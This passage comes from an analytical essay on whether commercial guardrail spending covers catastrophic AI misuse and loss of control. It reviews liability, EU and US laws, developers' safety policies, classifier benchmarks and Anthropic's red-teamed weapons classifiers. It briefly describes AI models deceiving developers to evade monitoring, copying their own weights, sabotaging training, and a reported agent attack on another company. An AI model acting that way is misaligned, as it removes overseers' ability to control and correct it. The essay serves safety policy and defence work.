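But a free filter serves its commercial purpose once cautious companies are willing to use the main model. They are likely to test it for sexual content, insults and advice on self-harm, because their users will encounter those problems. A weapons category looks reassuring, but few of these companies could tell how well it works. The category was also a tiny part of the data for the first Llama Guard. Commercial motives can therefore produce a filter with a category for catastrophic misuse that nobody has worked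 very hard on.

### Who bears the loss when a filter fails

A company will normally pay for protection up to the amount it expects to lose without it. Suppose a retailer's chatbot has a 5% chance each year of leaking customer data, and a leak would cost the retailer $4 million. A filter that prevented this would be worth $200,000 a year to the retailer.

Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance each year that the chatbot gives someone the missing piece of a plan to start a pandemic, which would do $10 trillion of damage. Preventing this is worth $10,000 a year to the world. Even if the pandemic would bankrupt the retailer, its owners can lose only their $2 billion, so the same protection is worth $2 a year to them. If 100,000 companies were in the same position, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year, but together they would have a reason to spend only $200,000 a year on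 preventing it.

The figures are invented, but the gap doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Economists call the part of the harm that falls on others an externality. A company has little financial reason to buy a better pathogen filter for its chatbot, just as factory owners had little financial reason to clean up smoke that drifted over other people's houses.

The retailer may be sensible to ignore the problem. Its chatbot probably runs on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which can filter dangerous requests before the retailer sees an answer. Someone planning an attack also has little reason to use a shop's chatbot when they could use the underlying model directly or download an open-weight one. The lack of weapons functions in guardrail products therefore doesn't prove that anyone was careless, but it makes companies' spending on these products a poor measure of how well the world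 is protected from catastrophic misuse.

A defender of premise 1 can reply that the law and public opinion make the company bear part of the loss. Victims can sue, insurers can raise the company's premiums, and customers can leave. If these costs are high enough, the company has a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers even if it doesn't care about them.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and disrupted airlines. Delta Air Lines, passengers and shareholders sued. CrowdStrike recorded $177.8 million in expenses from the incident, after insurance, over the two financial years to January 2026. Expenses that large give any software company a reason to test its updates more carefully.

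It was also only about 2% of CrowdStrike's revenue over those two years. Revenue grew by 22% in the second year, down from 29% the year before, so CrowdStrike may have lost some business because of the incident, but most customers evidently stayed. A federal court in Texas dismissed the shareholders' class action, which is now closed, and the passengers' case, which they have appealed. Part of Delta's case is still going ahead. The passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and so far the courts have given them nothing. Victims of a biological attack would be in a similar position if they sued the company whose chatbot helped the attacker.

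The comparison isn't exact. An attack that killed thousands would provoke far more anger than a day of cancelled flights, and courts and politicians might treat the AI company much more harshly. But everyone knew within hours that CrowdStrike's update had caused the crashes, whereas an attacker might have used several AI systems, textbooks and a friend's help, and lawyers would have to show that one particular answer had made the difference.

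Liability and reputation are therefore likely to matter most to frontier developers, because they are well known, their models would have supplied the dangerous knowledge, and they have enormous businesses to lose. They can also build classifiers into their own systems rather than buy them from a guardrail vendor. A retailer that put its logo on another company's model could blame the developer, so it would have much less reason to pay for a better filter.

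## What laws and company safety policies require

A government can require a filter even if no customer would pay for it. Premise 1 covers regulators as well as buyers, and two kinds of law are relevant to it. Content laws restrict what people can find or create online and apply to a great many companies. Catastrophic-risk laws apply only to developers of the most capable models and require them to address the risk that a model contributes to mass harm. Both create work for people who build filters, but a filter that keeps abuse images off a website won't detect a question about growing anthrax.

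### Content laws

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to search engines and to services where users share material with each other, if they have links to the UK. According to 2024 guidance from the regulator, Ofcom, this includes chatbots that search the web or let users share their output with other users. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. For some services, Ofcom recommends particular tools, such as software that compares uploaded pictures with a database of known abuse images. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

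The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, search engines and companies that host other people's material. The largest, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, also have to assess and reduce wider risks such as the spread of illegal content. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act forbids authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor what users send or store, so it doesn't require a general filter.

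Both laws may require a platform to act when someone posts bomb-making instructions for others to read, but neither was written for an AI's private answer to a technical question about a pathogen.

A recent amendment to the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a filter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed for this purpose and any other system that lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible output. The ban applies to using these systems as well as selling them, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

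A general image generator without safeguards could therefore become an illegal product. Its developer might comply by removing sexual images from the training data, but if the model can already produce such images, the obvious solution is to filter requests and results. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is good evidence that regulators create demand for filters, although these filters recognise faces and naked bodies.

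### Catastrophic-risk laws

One European law and three American ones deal with catastrophic risk directly. None of them requires a filter.

| Law | Developers it binds | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Those whose models pose "systemic risk" | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
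| California's SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely the same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
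| Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Full duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $700 million for selling an image generator without safeguards against intimate images, and up to $300 million for neglecting the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon. California could fine the developer $1 million for breaking the rules on weapons it set for itself. Fines alone would therefore give the developer more reason to work on image filters than on preventing weapons misuse.

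The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate others, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. Under Article 55, developers must then assess and reduce the risks from the model's development, release and use, but they can decide how.

The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can choose to sign the Code as a way of complying with the Act. Meta declined, though Article 55 still applies to it. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. They must define in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may proceed with a model only if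 they judge that its risks stay within that limit by a suitable margin.

Filtering a model's inputs and outputs is only one of eight safety measures the Code gives as examples. A developer could also remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, or restrict access to vetted users. But the developer must test that whatever measures it chooses withstand jailbreaks, and independent evaluators must usually assess the model too. A developer that wanted to sell the public a model with advanced knowledge of virology would find it hard to meet these conditions without a good filter.

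The Code also calls for signatories, in many cases, to adopt at least the state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond existing best practice. This could increase the value of safety-motivated work. If a university researcher published an inexpensive way to recognise disguised questions about pathogens, every signatory with a dangerous enough model would have a legal reason to use that method or something as good.

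That depends on EU regulators noticing when the state of the art has moved. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. These companies can build their own classifiers, so the law creates little business for guardrail vendors.

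California's law relies mainly on disclosure. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, and use outside assessors. A developer that promised only to train its models to refuse dangerous requests could comply without running a classifier.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency on this scale is not enough, although the group acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments. The law also excludes risk from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than another such AI model, so after an attack, a developer could argue that its model had only repeated a textbook.

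New York's legislators had planned a stricter law, but they replaced much of their text with California's and dropped mandatory audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new state office can still write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York could become more demanding without passing another law.

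Illinois kept the audit requirement, and the first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the revenue threshold if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publishing their reports. Auditors need technical expertise in frontier safety, so the law should create paid work for people who have it.

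An audit may reveal little about how well a filter works. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the classifier it had promised without learning how many disguised requests got through. This would change if the company's framework promised a minimum recall, but the law doesn't require such a promise.

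### The same laws cover an AI that escapes control

The catastrophic-risk laws also count against premise 4, that nobody comparable pays for takeover-relevant monitoring, because they deal with loss of control alongside misuse.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Only the first is purely about misuse. The definition apparently wouldn't cover a cyberattack in which a hacker closely directed an AI through each step.

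The incident-reporting rules are also stricter about the AI's own behaviour than about misuse. If a user jailbreaks a model and gets instructions for a weapon, the developer has to report it to the state only if harm results. But if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 15 days even if nobody is hurt.

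Large developers also have to send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Their published frameworks must cover the danger that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Ordinary guardrail products would miss this danger because no customer sees the internal use. Illinois requires frameworks to address internal use too, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's law probably has similar requirements, given how much it borrowed from California's.

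The EU Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It treats AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled staff and industrial spies. Signatories must guard against a model copying its own parameters elsewhere or sabotaging the training of other models. If a model does copy itself elsewhere, the company must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved. These security rules don't apply to a model weaker than one anybody can already download.

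A company could meet many of these duties without running a monitor of the kind OpenAI uses on its coding agents. The Code's specific measures against self-copying and sabotage are isolated computing environments and checks on training data. The Code mentions monitoring a model's hidden chain of thought only as an example of how to gather information after release. Takeover-relevant monitors are therefore in much the same legal position as misuse classifiers, which can help a company comply but are not required.

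Another weakness of California's reporting rule is that the 15 days start when the developer discovers the deception, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents will have less to report. The law may even discourage developers from monitoring, unless they have promised to do so in their frameworks.

Policymakers also lack a shared, practical understanding of "loss of control", according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, although the term appears in SB 53, in the EU Code and in some companies' safety policies. A regulator can ask whether a classifier blocks questions about anthrax, but would find it harder to specify the early signs that an AI is escaping control. A company can more easily satisfy a vague requirement by writing a document.

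So regulators have given about ten companies a reason to work on both problems, though this doesn't show that the companies spend similar amounts on each.

### How a policy puts a classifier to work

Anthropic and OpenAI both deployed weapons classifiers before any of these four laws applied to them. The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, and California's followed in 2026. The companies deployed the classifiers under their own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

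Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had not established that the model met this threshold, but its tests could no longer rule it out. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, which meant stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers that blocked a narrow range of requests about these weapons.

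Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway. The framework requires a High model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. The agent's safeguards included automated monitors that checked conversations for dangerous biology.

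In both cases, the developer paid for the classifier because its own policy made protection a condition of releasing a valuable product. It didn't need customers to ask for a pathogen filter or a government to fine it for lacking one. This partly supports the market argument, since well-funded developers were paying for protection against catastrophic misuse. But premise 1 is wrong about who pays. Safety-motivated staff may also have done much to shape the policies, and if so, the spending can't show that such people are unnecessary.

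The policies also cover misalignment, but they lead less directly to a working monitor. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 set another threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level. Monitoring could be part of that case, but so could evidence that the model was well aligned or not capable enough to do much damage.

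Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, in effect since February 2026, requires the company to assess dangers including sabotage by AI systems with extensive access. The company publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports. Such a report is weaker than a rule that a monitor must run before release, but outsiders can criticise its argument.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets full thresholds for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It lists a model's ability to hide its capabilities or undermine safeguards under "research categories", which don't have such thresholds. It also describes safeguards against a misaligned model, including oversight of the model's actions. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked another company, so the framework may soon require more.

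### What happens when a company relaxes its policy

Companies can change the safety policies they write for themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't make a model adequately safe. Version 3 of its policy dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone who counts on developers to handle misuse has to consider whether they could drop their classifiers too.

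SB 53 makes it slightly harder for a developer to switch off a misuse classifier, because the developer can be fined if its safety framework still requires one. But it can change the framework first without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification could be that competitors have no such classifier. In Illinois, an auditor would then check the company against the weaker framework.

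European law gives more protection. A signatory to the Code that revises its framework has to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, but Article 55 still requires the company to reduce systemic risks, regardless of what it has promised in its own policy. If the AI Office thought the remaining safeguards inadequate, a clear explanation of why the company had weakened them would not be a defence.

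Keeping the pledge to pause that Anthropic gave up would also have cost much more than running a classifier. A developer that pauses could lose its customers to a competitor within months, while a weapons classifier requires some extra computing and inconveniences a few biologists. Anthropic kept its weapons classifiers when it dropped the pledge, and other developers would probably also abandon a pause before a cheap filter that protects them from scandal.

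The same reasoning gives less assurance that companies will improve their classifiers. If a better classifier would double the computing cost or refuse many more legitimate questions, a company under pressure may decide that the existing one is good enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. One careless company could therefore lead others to weaken their protections, and none of them would necessarily owe California a fine, because each would still be following its own framework.

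## What stopping catastrophic misuse requires beyond commercial filters

Premise 2 is that the filters companies pay for are the kind that prevents catastrophic misuse. A weapons classifier on a frontier model can work in much the same way as a guardrail on a shop's chatbot, since both check messages and flag some of them, but it has to work under much harder conditions.

| | Guardrail on a company's chatbot | Weapons classifier on a frontier model |
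|---|---|---|
| Skill of the adversary | Mostly ordinary users, plus some attackers who reuse known tricks | A few people who may keep trying for weeks |
| Frequency of harmful cases | Common enough for staff to see them regularly | Extremely rare |
| Cost of one miss | An angry customer, a data leak or a fine | In the worst case, thousands of deaths |
| Expertise needed to label examples | Knowledge of the company's rules | Knowledge of fields such as virology or nuclear engineering |
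| Tolerance for wrongly blocked users | Some, if customers can rephrase the question or reach a person | Almost none across all traffic, but more within a few dangerous topics |

Customers report many of the mistakes that a company's filter makes, but a bioterrorist who gets a helpful answer from a model won't report it. A frontier developer therefore has to pay people to look for these failures.

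### Why a good filter can fail on rare cases

Suppose a company's filter checks 10,000 chats, of which 100 are abusive. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, it catches 95 of the abusive chats and wrongly flags about 50 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the flagged chats are abusive, and one employee could read all of the roughly 145 in a few days.

Now suppose a frontier developer runs the same classifier on 10 million chats, of which 10 are dangerous. The classifier catches 9 or 10 of them but also raises about 50,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 5,000 is correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged chat, reading them all takes more than 8,000 hours. The developer could block flagged chats automatically, but that would block about 50,000 harmless ones. Many of these would probably come from scientists and students, because their questions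 look most like dangerous ones.

The developer can add a second classifier that checks only the chats flagged by the first. Suppose the second classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Dangerous or abusive chats caught | Harmless chats flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, one stage | 95 of 100 | About 50 | About 2 in 3 |
| Developer, one stage | 9 or 10 of 10 | About 50,000 | About 1 in 5,000 |
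| Developer, two stages | About 9 of 10 | About 500 | About 1 in 56 |

A reviewer could now read every flagged chat in about 85 hours. The second classifier runs on 0.5% of the traffic, so even if it cost 200 times as much per chat as the first, it would only double the total bill. But a dangerous chat has to trigger both classifiers, which lowers overall recall to about 90%.

The second stage would probably do worse than this in practice, because the only harmless chats that reach it are those the first classifier has already flagged. A model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic may well flag more than 1% of these chats.

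These numbers are invented, and developers don't publish how many of their users are planning mass murder. In this example, the two stages together wrongly flag 0.005% of harmless chats, one-hundredth the rate of the company's filter. The company has little reason to pay for that improvement, because it would save an employee from reading roughly 50 chats. A vendor might therefore stop improving its product long before a frontier developer could use it.

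### What commercial products caught in an independent test

Vendors publish impressive detection rates, but outsiders have rarely checked them. In early 2025, researchers at the French AI safety centre CeSIA did so with a benchmark called BELLS. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares five specialised products with six general language models, which the researchers simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

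The test contained 990 plain prompts, split evenly between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions of such prompts that used known types of jailbreak. GPT-4 provisionally sorted the plain prompts, and two safety experts had to agree on every borderline or harmful label.

Half of a system's overall score depends on not flagging harmless prompts, a quarter on catching plain harmful prompts, and a quarter on catching jailbreaks, so a program that never flagged anything would score 0.5. The last column of the table shows how many plain questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons each system caught.

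| System | Type | Overall score | Plain weapons questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 0.926 | 100% |
| Grok 2 | General model | 0.896 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 0.890 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model | 0.851 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 0.839 | 100% |
| Mistral Large | General model | 0.825 | 100% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Specialised | 0.820 | 100% |
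| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 0.810 | 63% |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | Specialised | 0.700 | 0% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | Specialised | 0.665 | 20% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | Specialised | 0.646 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Moderation model | No overall score | 70% |

NeMo, the best of the specialised products, itself relied on a general model in this test, sending each prompt to GPT-3.5 with more elaborate instructions. The open-source filter from Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought later that year, caught none of the plain weapons questions.

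LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did badly on these questions because they mainly look for jailbreaks, and a plain question contains none. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that some products flagged every question written in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

A vendor could fairly object that its jailbreak detector was never meant to judge the content of a question. The researchers reply that a real misuse filter has to detect both jailbreaks and harmful content. The vendor's objection also weakens premise 2, because if a popular product isn't meant to recognise a question about nerve gas, the money spent on it hardly counts as spending on that problem.

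The test doesn't show that GPT-4 would make a good weapons classifier. Each category had only about 30 harmful prompts, and many were openly harmful requests. A specialist's disguised question would be much harder to recognise. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless prompts, which would mean 150,000 false alarms in the developer's 10 million chats. The test covered only single messages from users, so a product that also checks the AI's answers might do better than its score suggests. Vendors have probably also improved their products since the test.

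One reader of the post pointed out that developers would want to check every query, and that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computation required. The researchers thought this could be worthwhile where safety is critical. A retailer that answers questions about delivery times probably wouldn't find it worthwhile, and a frontier developer that can get similar protection with much less computation might not either.

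### Newer comparisons, including Llama Guard 4

General models still do well in a much larger test from October 2026. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 183,977 examples of text, images, audio and video. The overall score, out of 100, combines how well a model catches harmful requests, lets ordinary ones through, and avoids false alarms from misleading cues. The top two were general models with no special training as filters. MiMo-V2.5, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 91.9, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.6. The best dedicated guardrail, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0.

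Being a general model isn't enough, however. The smallest one tested, with 3 billion parameters, scored only 32.3, mostly because it flagged many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues also replaced some inputs with blank images, silence or meaningless text, which a filter ought to let through. The dedicated guardrail MultiGuard flagged 77% of these. It also had the highest score for catching jailbreaks, but since it flags so many inputs with no harmful content, that score doesn't show that it can recognize what makes an attack harmful.

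Specialized training can still help. When Wang and colleagues trained the general model Qwen3-Omni-30B as a filter, its score for catching jailbreaks rose by 21.2 points, which put it slightly ahead of Gemini, but its score for ignoring misleading cues fell by 12.4 points. Filter research can therefore improve on a general model of this size, but researchers have to watch for new false alarms. None of the benchmark's ten risk categories is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, so the results are only indirect evidence about catastrophic misuse.

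Meta's Llama Guard 4 did poorly in two other comparisons from 2026. Both use the F1 score, which is high only if recall and precision (the share of flags that are right) are both high. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on almost 2,000 prompts in English and Chinese. Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5%, compared with 73.1% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and 91.2% for the best model, PolyGuard-8B.

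In the other comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) averaged F1 scores across six sets of test questions. Llama Guard 4 scored 75.8%, Llama Guard 3 78.1%, and the researchers' own filter 84.9%. But Llama Guard 4 let through 93% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, while the more accurate WildGuard let through only 77%. A company offering a free filter to attract businesses might well care more about avoiding complaints than about high recall.

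An F1 score also depends heavily on the base rate. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts are harmful. The one-stage classifier in the invented example above would have an F1 score of 78% on the company's chats and 0.04% on the developer's, with the same recall and false positive rate on both. A vendor could therefore top every public leaderboard with a product that would give a frontier developer an unmanageable number of false alarms.

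### How much specialist knowledge adds

A public benchmark of disguised questions about pathogens would be dangerous, but Choi and colleagues built a similar test for finance, medicine and law. The harmful requests among its 2,275 examples use technical terms, such as "haircut", that a layperson might not recognise as suspicious.

| Filter | F1 score on specialist prompts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.5% |
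| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% |
| ExpGuard without specialist training data | 85.3% |

OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools, which developers can call from their own software, missed nearly all of the harmful requests. This isn't very surprising, since they mostly look for things like hate, violence and sexual content. But a company that relied on one of them to stop its chatbot from helping with fraud would be almost unprotected.

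The last two rows show the effect of specialist data most clearly, because they compare the same model with and without it. The data raised the score by 8 points, so subject knowledge helps even a filter that is already good at recognising harmful requests in general.

Adding this knowledge to the filter took little work from human experts. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, checked them by hand, and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them. Three other general models then labelled each prompt, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same category. For the financial part of the test, some of the paper's authors with banking experience checked the labels and agreed with the models almost every time. Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the other two parts, so the scores for those parts are less trustworthy.

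It's hard to say how well this would work for weapons. Wikipedia explains most financial terms well enough for a model to invent a fraud, but it contains much less about the practical problems of growing a pathogen. Few people could write realistic examples and notice when a model's label is wrong. Their work would also create a collection of dangerous questions that somebody would have to keep secure.

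### Better filters without filter research

These results imply that progress in general AI will produce better filters even if nobody researches filtering. A vendor that sends each message to a general model, as NeMo did in the BELLS test, can improve its product by switching to a newer model. General models can also write and label the training data for smaller filters. Someone who spends a year slightly improving a moderation model may find that a general model released in the meantime performs better.

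Newer models can recognise more harmful requests, but they can also give more useful help to anyone who gets past the filter. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, warns that developers want filters to be fast, so they may use a small model to check a much more capable one. The small model can miss things that the larger one can interpret correctly. Better general models don't close this gap if they are too slow or expensive to use as filters.

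Models also don't always act on their own judgments about whether a prompt is harmful. In the BELLS study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were inconsistent with its judgments on roughly 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than 50%. Claude, for instance, answered some questions that it classified as harmful when asked separately. Somebody therefore still has to build a separate check and connect it to the system, though the check can be simple. When the researchers let three general models vote on a sample of 100 prompts, the best detection rate rose from 90% to 94%, with few false alarms.

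General progress therefore makes research on ordinary moderation less valuable, but it doesn't directly solve the problems of cost, false alarms and determined attackers. Anthropic's work on weapons classifiers has concentrated on these problems.

### What Anthropic built and how it tested it

*Constitutional Classifiers* gives examples of the rules Anthropic used to generate the classifiers' training data. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. The permitted topics matter because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry may block all chemistry.

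A version of Anthropic's model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote thousands of questions and answers on these topics. The researchers rewrote the examples in many styles and languages, and had a model generate new attacks to train on. They added harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new data instead of hiring people to write every example.

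Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the full text would make the product feel slow. After each new piece of text, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best attacker got six answers. One report looked like a success only because a programming error let some text through after the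 classifier had flagged it.

This early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then trained a better one to block information about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks that were not in its training data. It refused more than 95% of them, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues combined the two-stage design with linear probes and again paid people to attack the new system.

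| | Early version, 2025 | Improved version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks, ten questions | Automated attacks on chemical weapons safeguards | Over 1,700 hours of human attacks, eight questions |
| Result | At most six questions answered in similar detail to an unprotected model | Over 95% of attacks refused | No attack got answers to all eight in similar detail to an unprotected model |
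| Refusals | Much higher than in later versions | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of real traffic |
| Computing cost | Not the aim of this version | 23.7% more than without classifiers | 40 times less than a single classifier that reads each full exchange |

In 10 million requests, an extra 0.38 percentage points would mean 38,000 more refusals, while a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the improvement is clearly large. The two-stage design also saves a lot of computing, as the invented example suggests it should, although this saving is relative to a more compute-intensive Anthropic classifier, not the 2025 system.

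Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Mariaccia and colleagues wanted to include the classifiers in BELLS but couldn't, because outsiders had no access to them. The attackers in the 2025 test were independent, but Anthropic chose the questions and judged the answers. The 1,700 hours in the newer test are only about what one person works in a year. A popular AI system could easily attract more effort than that, and a successful attacker might share the method with everyone.

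The tests also count a system as successful if it keeps attackers from getting reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions that come up during a project. Anthropic's researchers focus on this because they argue that someone without scientific training would need such answers. The attackers in 2025 did get some harmful information, so an expert who was missing only one piece of a plan might still get help from a system that passed.

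Even so, this is much closer to what premise 2 requires than any product in the BELLS test. The premise is at least partly true of Anthropic's spending on its own classifiers, but mostly false of what companies spend on guardrails, because those products often don't screen for dangerous knowledge at all, and nobody has shown that the ones that do can withstand weeks of skilled attack.

### When the words don't reveal the danger

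Some requests would be hard to judge even for a filter that understood the text perfectly. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might ask the same question about how antibodies recognise a virus, and the right response depends on who is asking and why. Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma. A filter that judges only the text has to block some honest researchers or let some attackers through, wherever the developer sets the threshold. Asking users to explain their purpose does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can lie.

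He proposes that developers check who their users are, though most questions would need no check. A classifier would recognise topics such as advanced virology, and the system would answer questions on them only if the user had proved, for example, that they worked at a recognised research institution. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. This makes the classifier's task easier in one way, because it only has to recognise the subject and not guess the user's intentions.

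This proposal is untested and has drawbacks. Independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries might find it hard to get approval, and users would have to reveal more about themselves. But it shows why protection may need more than a better filter. A vendor that sees only anonymous text can't make this check, but a developer can, because it knows which account sent the request and can ask for proof of identity.

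### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

Suppose testers needed 40 hours to get one dangerous answer from a protected model. How safe that makes the model depends on how many answers an attacker needs and how long attackers will keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set limit. Three of the paper's six authors are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

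The example concerns people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause mass harm. Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Paid testers then try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer records how long each additional request takes them.

The developer tests its classifiers separately from its account bans. If it banned testers every time they triggered an alarm, testers would spend most of their time creating new accounts and would find few weaknesses in the classifiers. In the main test, the developer therefore doesn't ban testers, but adds time to their record whenever they would have been banned. Another group of testers measures how long it takes to recover from a ban.

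The next step is to calculate how much risk the AI adds:

added risk = a × D × ∫ [p_AI(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt is p_AI(t) with the AI and p_none(t) without it, and f(t) is the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The integral averages the difference between the two chances over everyone who makes an attempt.

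The testers' results determine p_AI(t) for the protected model. If r requests would take a time of r/Q with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards for all of them takes an extra E(r), then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress as before, but more slowly, and less patient people give up before reaching the same point.

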